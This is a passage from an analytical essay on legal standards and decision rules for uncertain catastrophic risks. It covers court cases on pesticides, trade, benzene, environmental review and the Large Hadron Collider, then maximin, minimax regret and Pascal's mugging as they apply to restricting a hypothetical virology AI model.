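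The most recent major ruling, *PAN Europe v Commission* of December 2025, went against the Commission for being too permissive. The case concerned cypermethrin, an insecticide the EU first approved in 2005. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority identified four critical areas of concern, including a high risk to insects and similar animals that farmers don't mean to kill. The Commission renewed the approval with conditions in 2021. PAN Europe, a campaign group, challenged the renewal and lost in the General Court in 2024.

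On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed with the campaigners. Its *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) states that under the precautionary principle "there is no presumption" that a pesticide product is harmless. Nobody had examined the long-term toxicity of the product as farmers spray it, and the Commission had taken this lack of research as a sign that there was no problem. The judges held that the law requires proof of at least one safe use under realistic conditions. Testing each ingredient alone is not enough, because ingredients can interact. The proof must also include specific tests that can rule out long-term toxicity.

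This is close to a rule-out standard, which applies safeguards unless someone has shown that the danger is absent. PAN Europe did not have to estimate the probability of harm, because EU pesticide law had already put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. But cypermethrin stayed on the market after PAN Europe won in court. According to PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*, the Commission took seven months to respond and then opened a review instead of withdrawing approval.

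None of these products is much like an AI model, but telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, the subject of a pending Estonian case, is a little closer because the danger comes from what somebody might do with it. *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises Ćapeta's advice to the judges in March 2026, which does not bind them. Ćapeta thinks a government may exclude equipment because its manufacturer threatens national security, but that it must assess the particular equipment, how the network would use it and the risks of that use, rather than rely on a general suspicion.

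### Hormones and salmon

Precautions get more scrutiny under trade law, because a health rule can be a disguised way to keep out foreign goods. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to base their food safety and animal health measures on a risk assessment. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body decided two cases about what that assessment must contain.

In *EC–Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe invoked the precautionary principle. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the principle could not override the duty to base measures on a risk assessment, but it did not set a very demanding standard for that assessment. The WTO agreement at issue refers to the "potential" for adverse effects from substances in food, and the Appellate Body read "potential" to mean a possibility, not a probability. The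 assessment did not have to show a minimum level of risk, and it could consider how farmers might misuse the hormones in practice. The Appellate Body excluded only "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that always remains because science can't prove that a substance will never do harm.

Europe still lost because its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general but had not examined the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, George Lucier, did estimate a probability. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat with added oestrogen. That would have meant about 190 cases among the roughly 190 million girls and women then living in the EU. The Appellate Body gave the figure little weight because it did not come from Lucier's own research on such residues.

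*Australia–Salmon* concerned an Australian ban on uncooked salmon from Canada, which officials feared could introduce as many as 24 fish diseases. The agreement requires an evaluation of "likelihood" for pests and diseases, so the Appellate Body held that finding a possibility was not enough. Australia had to identify the diseases, evaluate how likely each was to arrive and spread, and what the consequences would be, and then assess how that likelihood would change under different protective measures. It could express the likelihood in words instead of numbers. It could also aim for zero risk, which an EU regulator cannot do under *Pfizer*. Australia lost because its report had not properly evaluated the likelihood.

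Australia also lost because its restrictions were inconsistent. It admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which posed at least as great a disease risk as the salmon. This reasoning is a legal version of Hansson's test of alternative causes. A government that restricted one AI model while allowing an equally capable one would be open to the same objection.

The two cases set different standards because the agreement uses different words for food and for disease, so neither supports a general rule about whether a possibility is enough. As an exception, the agreement lets a government that lacks sufficient evidence take a temporary measure based on what it has, as long as it looks for more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Europe did not rely on this exception in the first hormones case.

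Trade tribunals still use both decisions as guides, although WTO reports do not formally bind later panels. The Appellate Body considered the hormones dispute again in 2008 but did not decide whether Europe's newer evidence was good enough. It stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so it has not been able to revise either test since.

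### Leaded petrol

In the United States, the argument for precaution had its greatest success in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act let the agency control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that this wording required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel agreed, but the full appeals court in Washington reversed that decision by five votes to four.

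Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". A small chance of a great harm can therefore endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small harm. This is expected-loss reasoning, though the judges did not ask the agency to calculate an expected loss. The agency had many suggestive studies, none conclusive on its own, which indicated that people absorbed lead from the air and that children swallowed it in dust. The court allowed the agency to draw conclusions from relationships that were suspected but not fully confirmed, though not from guesswork.

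*Ethyl* favours the first adviser more than any other case here, because under it a severe enough harm can make up for a low probability. But the first adviser would still have to say something about how probable the harm is.

The precedent survives, and Congress reinforced it in 1977 by rewording the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. But in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that wanted to read a word like "endanger" broadly would now have to persuade the judges that its reading was the best one.

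### The benzene case

In 1980 the Supreme Court required more of a regulator than the *Ethyl* judges had. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA assumed that no level was safe. It chose the lowest limit companies could feasibly meet, without estimating how many workers fell ill at the old limit. It expected companies to spend $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million more in the first year.

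The Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion had a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion, which three colleagues joined in whole or in part, became the rule. It required OSHA to show a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal.

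The markers are hard to compare because one gives the risk from a single drink and the other gives the risk from a habit. Suppose 330 million people each drink eight glasses of water a day. At one in a billion per glass, about 960 of them would die every year. Over 70 years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 5,000. Stevens was giving illustrations, and he warned that the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket", but the difference between the markers still shows why a probability needs a defined period.

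OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, but the risk itself could be as low as one in a thousand. An agency restricting an AI model under such a law would have to show that the chance of an attack was probably high enough to matter. It could use cautious assumptions to do so, and it would not have to show that an attack would probably happen.

In 1987 OSHA succeeded in lowering the limit to 1 part per million, this time with an estimate that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, about 95 times Stevens's upper marker. There was already evidence of a risk in 1980, but OSHA had not calculated how large the risk was.

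Sunstein sees the law in this area as an early and incomplete safeguard against probability neglect. A court can strike down a rule if the agency adopted it because an outcome frightens people and did not consider how likely that outcome is. Sunstein cites a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court overturned a ban on most asbestos products because the costs were out of proportion to the benefits. The judges calculated that, for some of those products, the ban would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives over 13 years.

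The significant-risk test suits workplace hazards better than catastrophes. Righetti, for example, estimates that a more capable AI system could add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Spread over 8 billion people, this is a risk of 1.5 in a million per person per year, or about 1 in 15,000 over a 45-year career. A judge using only Stevens's markers might not consider that significant, although Righetti values the same risk at about $100 billion a year. Phillips-Robins notes that some agencies now ignore a catastrophic risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold, and proposes telling agencies not to do this.

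The benzene precedent still stands. A majority of the Court accepted the significant-risk requirement in 1981, and in 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to the law that gives OSHA its power to set safety standards. But the requirement comes from the wording of OSHA's statute, so it does not bind other agencies, and Congress could write a different test for AI.

### Worst-case analysis

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a regulation for cases in which important information was missing and too expensive or difficult to obtain. For eight years, an agency that wanted to go ahead without that information had to include a worst-case analysis in its study and indicate how probable the worst case was.

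Courts enforced this strictly. In 1983 one appeals court required an analysis of a supertanker losing its whole cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, although the Army Corps of Engineers considered the accident too unlikely to study. Another court required an analysis for herbicide spraying in Oregon. The agency in charge believed the herbicides were safe, but nobody could be certain they didn't cause cancer.

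The Council repealed the rule in 1986, complaining that it led to "endless hypothesis and speculation". Hansson makes much the same objection to mere possibilities, since an opponent of a project can always imagine something worse. The replacement rule still covered low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "based on pure conjecture". The *Pfizer* judges set almost the same requirement in 2002.

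In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Environmental Policy Act does not require agencies to analyse the worst case. The Forest Service had approved a plan for a ski resort in the mountains of Washington state, where critics feared for a herd of mule deer. An appeals court had held that the Forest Service should have analysed the worst case for the deer. The justices said that the Act had never required this, and that the Council on Environmental Quality was entitled to drop a rule that had drawn too much attention to "highly speculative harms". They added that an agency may make an unwise decision under the Act as long as it is an informed one.

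An agency may even assume that a remote harm will not happen. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license power plants on the assumption that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment, although the Commission had acknowledged that this was uncertain. The justices held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The court in *Ethyl* had used similar deference to uphold a restriction.

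Courts have disagreed about harm that a malicious person would have to cause, the kind the first adviser fears. In 2006 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not refuse to consider a terrorist attack on a nuclear waste storage site just because it could not quantify the probability. In 2009 another appeals court held that the environmental study for a nuclear plant in New Jersey could leave out terrorism, because terrorists would be the ones to cause an attack and the attack was too remote from the decision to license the plant.

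*Robertson* remains good law, but in 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 rule that replaced worst-case analysis. That year the Supreme Court also told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to defer heavily to agencies about how far an environmental study needs to go. Campaigners who want an agency to study a remote catastrophe now have less law to rely on than at any time since 1978.

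### Sonar and whales

People who want a court to stop something immediately usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in 14 training exercises off southern California, because the noise can injure whales. The lower courts imposed limits under a rule that plaintiffs with a strong case need to show only a possibility of irreparable harm.

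The Supreme Court rejected that rule as too lenient. Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. The Navy said that it had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed to the Navy's own forecast, which included some 8,000 cases of temporary hearing loss and 564 more serious injuries. The majority did not need to settle how likely the harm was, because it held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales.

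Ginsburg also argued that courts had traditionally accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the rest of a plaintiff's case was very strong. Some lower courts still relax the requirement to show likely success on the merits, but they no longer relax the requirement to show likely harm. The Supreme Court applied *Winter*'s four-part test again in 2024, in *Starbucks v. McKinney*.

*Winter* excludes almost all tail risks. Judges have not set a probability for "likely", but a 1% chance doesn't qualify on any ordinary reading, however severe the harm. A 1% chance of 10 million deaths would fail the test, even though the expected loss is 100,000 lives. Severity could still count towards the balance of hardships and the public interest, but a plaintiff also has to show that the harm is likely.

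Plaintiffs in a federal court must first have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury of their own that the defendant causes and the court can remedy. In a 2006 case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, an environmental group used statistics to establish standing. Experts estimated that the government's decision to allow some uses of the pesticide would give skin cancer to two to four of the group's nearly half a million members. The risk to any one member was below 1 in 100,000, but the judges accepted that at least one member would probably fall ill. The group lost on other grounds, and a year later the same court doubted whether every small increase in risk should count as an injury.

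The same statistical argument would not work for an engineered epidemic. Cases of skin cancer occur more or less independently, so a small risk to each of half a million people makes a few cases very likely. An epidemic would strike many of those people at once or none of them. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. A group of half a million would average about 0.6 deaths a year, but would have none in 999 years out of 1,000.

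### The collider suits

The best-known attempt to stop a catastrophe through the courts failed before any judge weighed the evidence. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii, relying on the National Environmental Policy Act, against the US Department of Energy and other bodies. They wanted to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider pending a further safety review, arguing that the collider might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth.

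Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. The United States did not control the collider and had contributed $531 million toward its cost of about $5.8 billion, so there was no major federal action for the Act to cover. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing. At most he had alleged potential adverse consequences, and "speculative fear of future harm" does not count as an injury. The court added that an order against the US government would not stop the collider, because the government didn't run it.

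Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave a fuller answer the same year, when a German citizen asked it to make the government act against the collider. The court held that she still had to show a coherent link between the experiments and the alleged harm, even though that harm was the destruction of the Earth. A general distrust of physics was not enough, the judges reasoned, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by predicting a large enough catastrophe.

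These judges had good reason to be wary, but they never tested whether the collider's safety case was sound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* argues that judges can and should evaluate such risks, using qualitative reasoning where ordinary risk assessment fails. That would at least address the chance that the physicists' models are wrong, which accounts for most of any realistic estimate of the probability of a collider disaster. The American ruling doesn't examine that chance, because plaintiffs who can't show standing never get to cross-examine the physicists.

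### What a possibility claim has to add

Most of these courts require at least two things beyond a claim that harm is possible. The first is evidence that links the harm to the particular product or activity, or at least to closely related ones, as in the antibiotics case. European officials had such evidence about feed additives but not about hormone residues in meat. The second is some assessment of likelihood, which often need not be a number. Australia could have described the likelihood in words, and the Council won against Pfizer without a numerical estimate. *EC–Hormones* required less on likelihood than the other cases, but it still ruled out relying on doubt that no study could ever remove.

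How much more a claim needs depends on who makes it. A regulator defending a restriction has the easiest task, because judges usually let officials choose how much risk to accept. Even so, OSHA lost the benzene case because it had not shown that the risk was significant, and the Commission lost the fipronil case because it had not examined the consequences of its restriction. A minister with a documented assessment of the virology model would have a good chance of avoiding both mistakes, if a statute gave the minister power to restrict the model.

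A private party demanding a restriction has a much harder task, unless a statute has already put the burden of proof on the producer. Pesticides need approval, so PAN Europe could win by pointing to tests that nobody had done. Wagner lost his case against a collider, which in the American courts' view did not even need an environmental study, although nobody could completely exclude the disaster he warned of. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the precautionary principle as an inner limit on the discretion of EU institutions, so it can be used to attack a permission as well as to defend a restriction. In 2007, for example, Sweden persuaded a European court to annul the approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the Commission had not dealt with studies of a possible link to Parkinson's disease.

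These cases count against Furedi's thesis that possibility arguments tend to win, at least in court. But they are a biased sample, because companies sue over restrictions that cost them a lot, while the many official precautions that industry accepts never reach court. Judges also see a claim only after lawyers have had months to find evidence for it, whereas a minister may have to respond the afternoon it is made.

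Courts can decide differently on the same evidence depending on whether a government is defending a restriction or a citizen is seeking an injunction. In the forecasting survey, biology and biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. If the harm is valued at about $1 trillion, the expected loss is $15 billion a year. A minister with the necessary legal powers could cite the forecast to defend a $1 billion restriction and would probably win. A citizen who asked an American court for an injunction based on the same forecast would probably lose, because a 1.5% chance of harm does not make injury likely.

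## Decision rules for catastrophes of unknown probability

Courts usually want some evidence of how likely a harm is, but sometimes nobody can give a minister a reliable estimate. The minister might then reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Some students in Pachur's studies chose between drugs this way, comparing only their worst side effects, but they could see the odds on the screen, so their choice was a mistake, at least by the standard of expected loss.

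### Four rules on one table

Suppose the virology model is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that releasing it would lead to an attack. The minister can release it or restrict it. If each unit in the table stands for $1 billion, the attack costs $1 trillion, as before.

| Option | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −1000 |
| Restrict | 0 | −5 |

The −5 is for harm that the restriction fails to prevent.

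Decision theorists begin by discarding any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. This rules out neither release nor restriction, because release is better if the model is safe and restriction is better if it is dangerous. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) holds that there are reasonable rules for choosing between the remaining options, but no single best one.

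Expected value extends expected loss to include gains. The minister multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, release is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* and restriction is worth −5*p*. Restriction is better when

$$-5p > 10 - 1010p \quad\text{, that is,}\quad p > \frac{10}{1005} \approx 1\%$$

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, −1000 and −5, and so favours restriction. It does not use *p*, so it would favour restriction even if *p* were one in a billion.

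Minimax regret favours the option whose largest regret is smaller, where regret is how much better the minister could have done by choosing differently. If the model is safe, restricting it has a regret of 10 and releasing it has none. If the model is dangerous, releasing it has a regret of 995, the difference between −1000 and −5, and restricting it has none. So this rule also favours restriction regardless of *p*.

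The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. The minister gives a fixed weight, *α*, to each option's worst outcome and the remaining weight to its best. If *α* is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. Release scores 10(1 − *α*) − 1000*α* and restriction scores −5*α*, so restriction scores higher when *α* is above about 1%. This is the expected-value calculation with *α* in place of *p*. But *α* measures the minister's pessimism, not the danger of the model, so a reassuring laboratory result that should lower *p* would leave *α* unchanged.

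Maximin and minimax regret agree on this table, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they agree only in special cases. They disagree when a precaution gives up a large benefit to avoid a small loss. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours the ban, whereas minimax regret favours the technology because banning it could cause a regret of $2 billion and allowing it a regret of only $10 million.

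Minimax regret has also been used in research on AI policy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses it to choose how a regulator should divide a company's computing power between safety research, capability research and customers, when the division must be fixed before anyone knows how well safety research works. In Gan's model, the regulator loses little by committing early, unless safety research also makes AI models more capable. But Gan still assumes a probability of catastrophe, 75% in one scenario and 25% in another, and so uses minimax regret for only part of the uncertainty.

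### When restriction could also end in catastrophe

So far, restriction has had no serious downside in this example. If restriction could let a less careful rival take the lead and cause an equally large catastrophe, the table needs a third column for the case where this happens and the minister's own model would have been safe.

| Option | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Restriction lets a reckless rival lead |
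|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −1000 | +10 |
| Restrict | 0 | −5 | −1000 |

Maximin no longer decides, because the worst outcome is −1000 either way. The other rules give these results, where *q* is the probability of the third column:

| Rule | Without the rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Restrict if *p* is above about 1% | Restrict if *p* exceeds *q* by about one percentage point |
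| Maximin | Restrict at any *p* | Tie |
| Minimax regret | Restrict at any *p* | Release, by 995 to 1,010 |
| Hurwicz | Restrict if *α* is above about 1% | Release at any *α* below 1 |

A small change in the estimated losses can change what minimax regret recommends. If the loss from the rival's catastrophe were 980 instead of 1,000, both maximin and minimax regret would favour restriction, and nobody can estimate such a loss to within 2%. An expected value calculation at least shows the minister what to find out. If *q* is 2%, for example, the restriction is justified only if *p* is above about 3%.

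Researchers disagree about how to fill in the third column. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a disaster that would hurt all competitors equally cancels out of each one's decision about whether to wait, so they race no matter how large it is. Similarly, when *p* equals *q* in the table, the two catastrophes offset each other and the small benefit of release determines the choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a case in which two countries expect a race to end in ruin but race anyway because each fears the other's lead more.

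*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing makes catastrophe more likely, because hurried developers put less effort into safety. Misuse could also cause a disaster long after someone has won the race. If so, the +10 for release in the third column is too high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on AI development that countries would enforce worldwide. If the agreement worked, restriction would not give anyone else the lead, and the minister could go back to the first table.

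### When maximin is reasonable

Defenders of maximin usually recommend it only in special circumstances. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner compares an offer of either receiving $100 or getting shot with an offer of either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second offer is clearly more sensible.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four conditions for using maximin, which Gardiner adapts from John Rawls's theory of justice: no reliable probabilities are available, the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

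For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. A filter that inconveniences a few virologists probably meets it. A ban on training more capable models does not, unless people care little about the medical advances they might lose. Gardiner thought climate change met all four conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that applying maximin to climate change would require heavy immediate spending and probably cause much higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about precaution even in standard environmental cases.

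Sunstein also worries that the conditions make the rule trivial. People don't need a theory to know that they should pay $1 to remove an uncertain catastrophe. The disputes are about expensive precautions, for which Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first option, but this makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal.

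The losses can include "miracles", Sunstein's term for uncertain but enormous benefits. Suppose a safe virology model could lead to a vaccine against every strain of influenza, so that releasing it would be worth 1,000 instead of 10. In the table without a rival, minimax regret would then narrowly favour release, because restriction could cause a regret of 1,000. Maximin would still favour restriction, however valuable the vaccine was.

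Following maximin can also use up a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If the society follows maximin, it might spend everything on preventing one of the catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly happen.

Even so, Sunstein doesn't reject the rule. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

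### How much do regulators really not know?

Economists have objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this assumes the person knows the odds, which people don't under Knightian uncertainty. Milton Friedman denied that such uncertainty exists, because people's choices show which probabilities they are acting on. By that reasoning, a minister who restricts the model in the first table is acting as if *p* were above 1%. But Sunstein points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from how two Labradors react to strangers or mysterious noises, which would describe the dogs' behaviour without showing how dangerous the noises are.

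Sunstein accepts that regulators are rarely completely ignorant. More often they know a range for the probability, which can be enough to decide. In the first table, restriction has the better expected value at any *p* between 2% and 30%, and release does at any *p* between 0.01% and 0.5%.

A decision is difficult when the range includes the break-even probability. Righetti's range for the yearly risk from a lone attacker with a more capable AI system runs from the baseline of 0.15% to 13%, so the increase could be anywhere from zero to almost 13 percentage points. The $1 billion restriction in the earlier example breaks even at an increase of 0.1 points, near the bottom of this range. A cautious minister would impose the restriction, but the range alone doesn't show that the true increase is probably above 0.1 points.

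Some philosophers would treat all the possibilities as equally likely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greg Bognar argues that this assumption, combined with expected value, gives the same answers as Gardiner's rule and makes that rule redundant. But Sunstein calls the assumption arbitrary, and in the tables the answer it gives depends on the number of columns. With two columns, *p* is 50%, and restriction is clearly better. Adding the rival's column reduces *p* to a third and makes release slightly better, although nobody has learned anything new about the virology model.

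Regulators may also lack the complete list of outcomes that all four rules need. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can imagine all the relevant events that frontier AI might cause. Maximin is especially sensitive to gaps in the list, because a single missing disaster can change an option's worst case.

### Maximin in AI regulation

The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. In his Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of unreliable probabilities by pointing out that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise figures. He concludes that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can quantify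 the costs and benefits.

Tokson also argues that experts can roughly estimate the risk of extinction from AI by breaking it down into the chances that developers build AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then wipes out humanity. Each step has partial precedents, such as game-playing programs that beat every human and invasive species that drive native animals to extinction. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

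If these estimates are reliable, Tokson doesn't need maximin. A 10% chance of catastrophe is ten times the break-even probability in the first table, so expected value already favours restriction. Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* argues more generally that expected value alone justifies a high degree of caution about novel and transformative technologies. If the estimates are too weak to calculate expected value, they might still show that the threat is realistic, which is one of Gardiner's conditions. Tokson would then have to show that people care little about the benefits a restriction gives up. This may be true of modest safety requirements, such as those in Tokson's example, the California bill SB 1047. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if it blocked benefits greater than the harms it prevented.

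### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Price's rule is that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people can ignore it. This is less extreme than maximin, because people can still ignore any finite harm if its probability is low enough. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argued that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the risk, given the harm a mistake would do, but did not claim to know how large the risk was.

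Taken literally, the rule is very strict. Suppose a serious air accident kills 150 people. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, about 50 million times as many. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the chance of extinction would have to be 50 million times lower than aviation's rate of one accident per 10 million flights, or about one in 500 trillion. Nobody could show that the risk from AI is that low, because the chance of an error in their reasoning would be far higher. As a test for releasing models, the rule would therefore block any model with a conceivable route to extinction.

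The philosopher Lara Buchak gives worse outcomes more weight but still counts the better ones. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, starts with an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of its probability. With two outcomes, the value of an option is

$$\text{worst} + r(1-p)\,(\text{best} - \text{worst})$$

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is expected value. Buchak's example for a cautious person is *r*(*x*) = *x*². In the first table, that person would restrict the model if *p* were above about 0.5%, instead of 1%. They would still release it given a reliable estimate of 0.1%, whereas maximin ignores *p*.

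Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ in how cautious they are, and that this matters most for gambles they take only once. Hundreds of coin flips will probably give a result close to the average, but a gamble that risks extinction can't be repeated after a loss. When choosing for others whose attitudes to risk are unknown, Buchak would assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. A minister deciding for the whole public could use this to justify an expensive restriction without claiming that nobody knows the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise argues that caution about bad outcomes is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities.

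### Matching one catastrophe with another

Neil Manson, another philosopher, objects to any rule that demands precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain the objection through Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, there is a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In the same way, a precaution could always cause a catastrophe of its own. Restricting the virology model might delay a vaccine and let a natural pandemic kill billions. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, concludes more generally that someone who tried to take precautions against every risk could neither act nor refrain from acting.

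Defenders of precaution reply that they never meant the principle to cover every risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and cites historical case studies in which the possible harms of regulating and not regulating were usually far from equal. Requiring some evidence before taking precautions rules out most of the invented catastrophes.

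Turner and Hartzell argue that a weak standard of evidence leaves the principle open to Manson's objection, while a strict one makes it useless in the uncertain cases it was designed for. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds a similar problem with proposals to protect any AI whose chance of being sentient is above some threshold. Estimates of that chance have such wide margins of error that nobody can be confident whether an AI is above or below the threshold.

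A moderate standard should be workable for the virology model, because researchers can test the model's marginal risk. They can also look for evidence about rivals, such as how close the rivals are and how well those rivals test their own models. If the evidence leaves a credible catastrophe on each side, the minister will have to compare *p* with *q*.

### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are large enough, expected value can also give absurd advice. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet anyway. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. The expected benefit is

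$$10^{18} \times 10^{-16} = 100 \text{ happy days}$$

for the price of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Under maximin, Pascal would have kept his money, because refusing could not leave him worse off than before. Maximin does worse in Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, described in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, where the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Anyone who follows maximin and believes that paying would prevent the deaths has to pay, however unlikely the threat is.

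The EA Forum article argues that work on reducing catastrophic risks is more like voting, where people accept a small chance of making a difference, than like paying Pascal's mugger. The median estimate from Righetti's panel, 0.1% a year, supports this for biological attacks, since it is 10 trillion times higher than the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise. Comparing AI restrictions to paying the mugger is fairer when their advocates count everyone who might ever live. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future.

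Pascal's first instinct is that the mugger is much less likely to return 2,000 times the contents of the wallet than ten times. This is a partial defence, because the expected benefit stays small if promises become less believable at least as fast as they grow. The mugger gets around it by first asking for one probability that covers every promise, however extravagant, and only then saying how large the promise is.

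People can make the same mistake with AI if they multiply the estimated chance of any attack with an engineered virus by the deaths in the worst possible attack. The top of Righetti's range for deaths is 100 times the bottom, so this could overstate the expected loss by up to a factor of 100.

Pascal could also limit how much any outcome can matter. That would stop the mugger, but imply that beyond some number, additional deaths hardly count. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected value calculations.

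### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

A simpler defence is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero when calculating expected value. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed this method in 2019 and named it after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had suggested much the same in 1714.

The effect of a probability cut-off depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, which could involve any of 1,000 equally likely viruses. The chance of an attack with any particular virus is one in a million. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the minister would ignore every virus and conclude that there was no danger. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining similar outcomes before applying the cut-off, which would restore the 1 in 1,000 chance, but people would then have to agree on which outcomes are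 similar.

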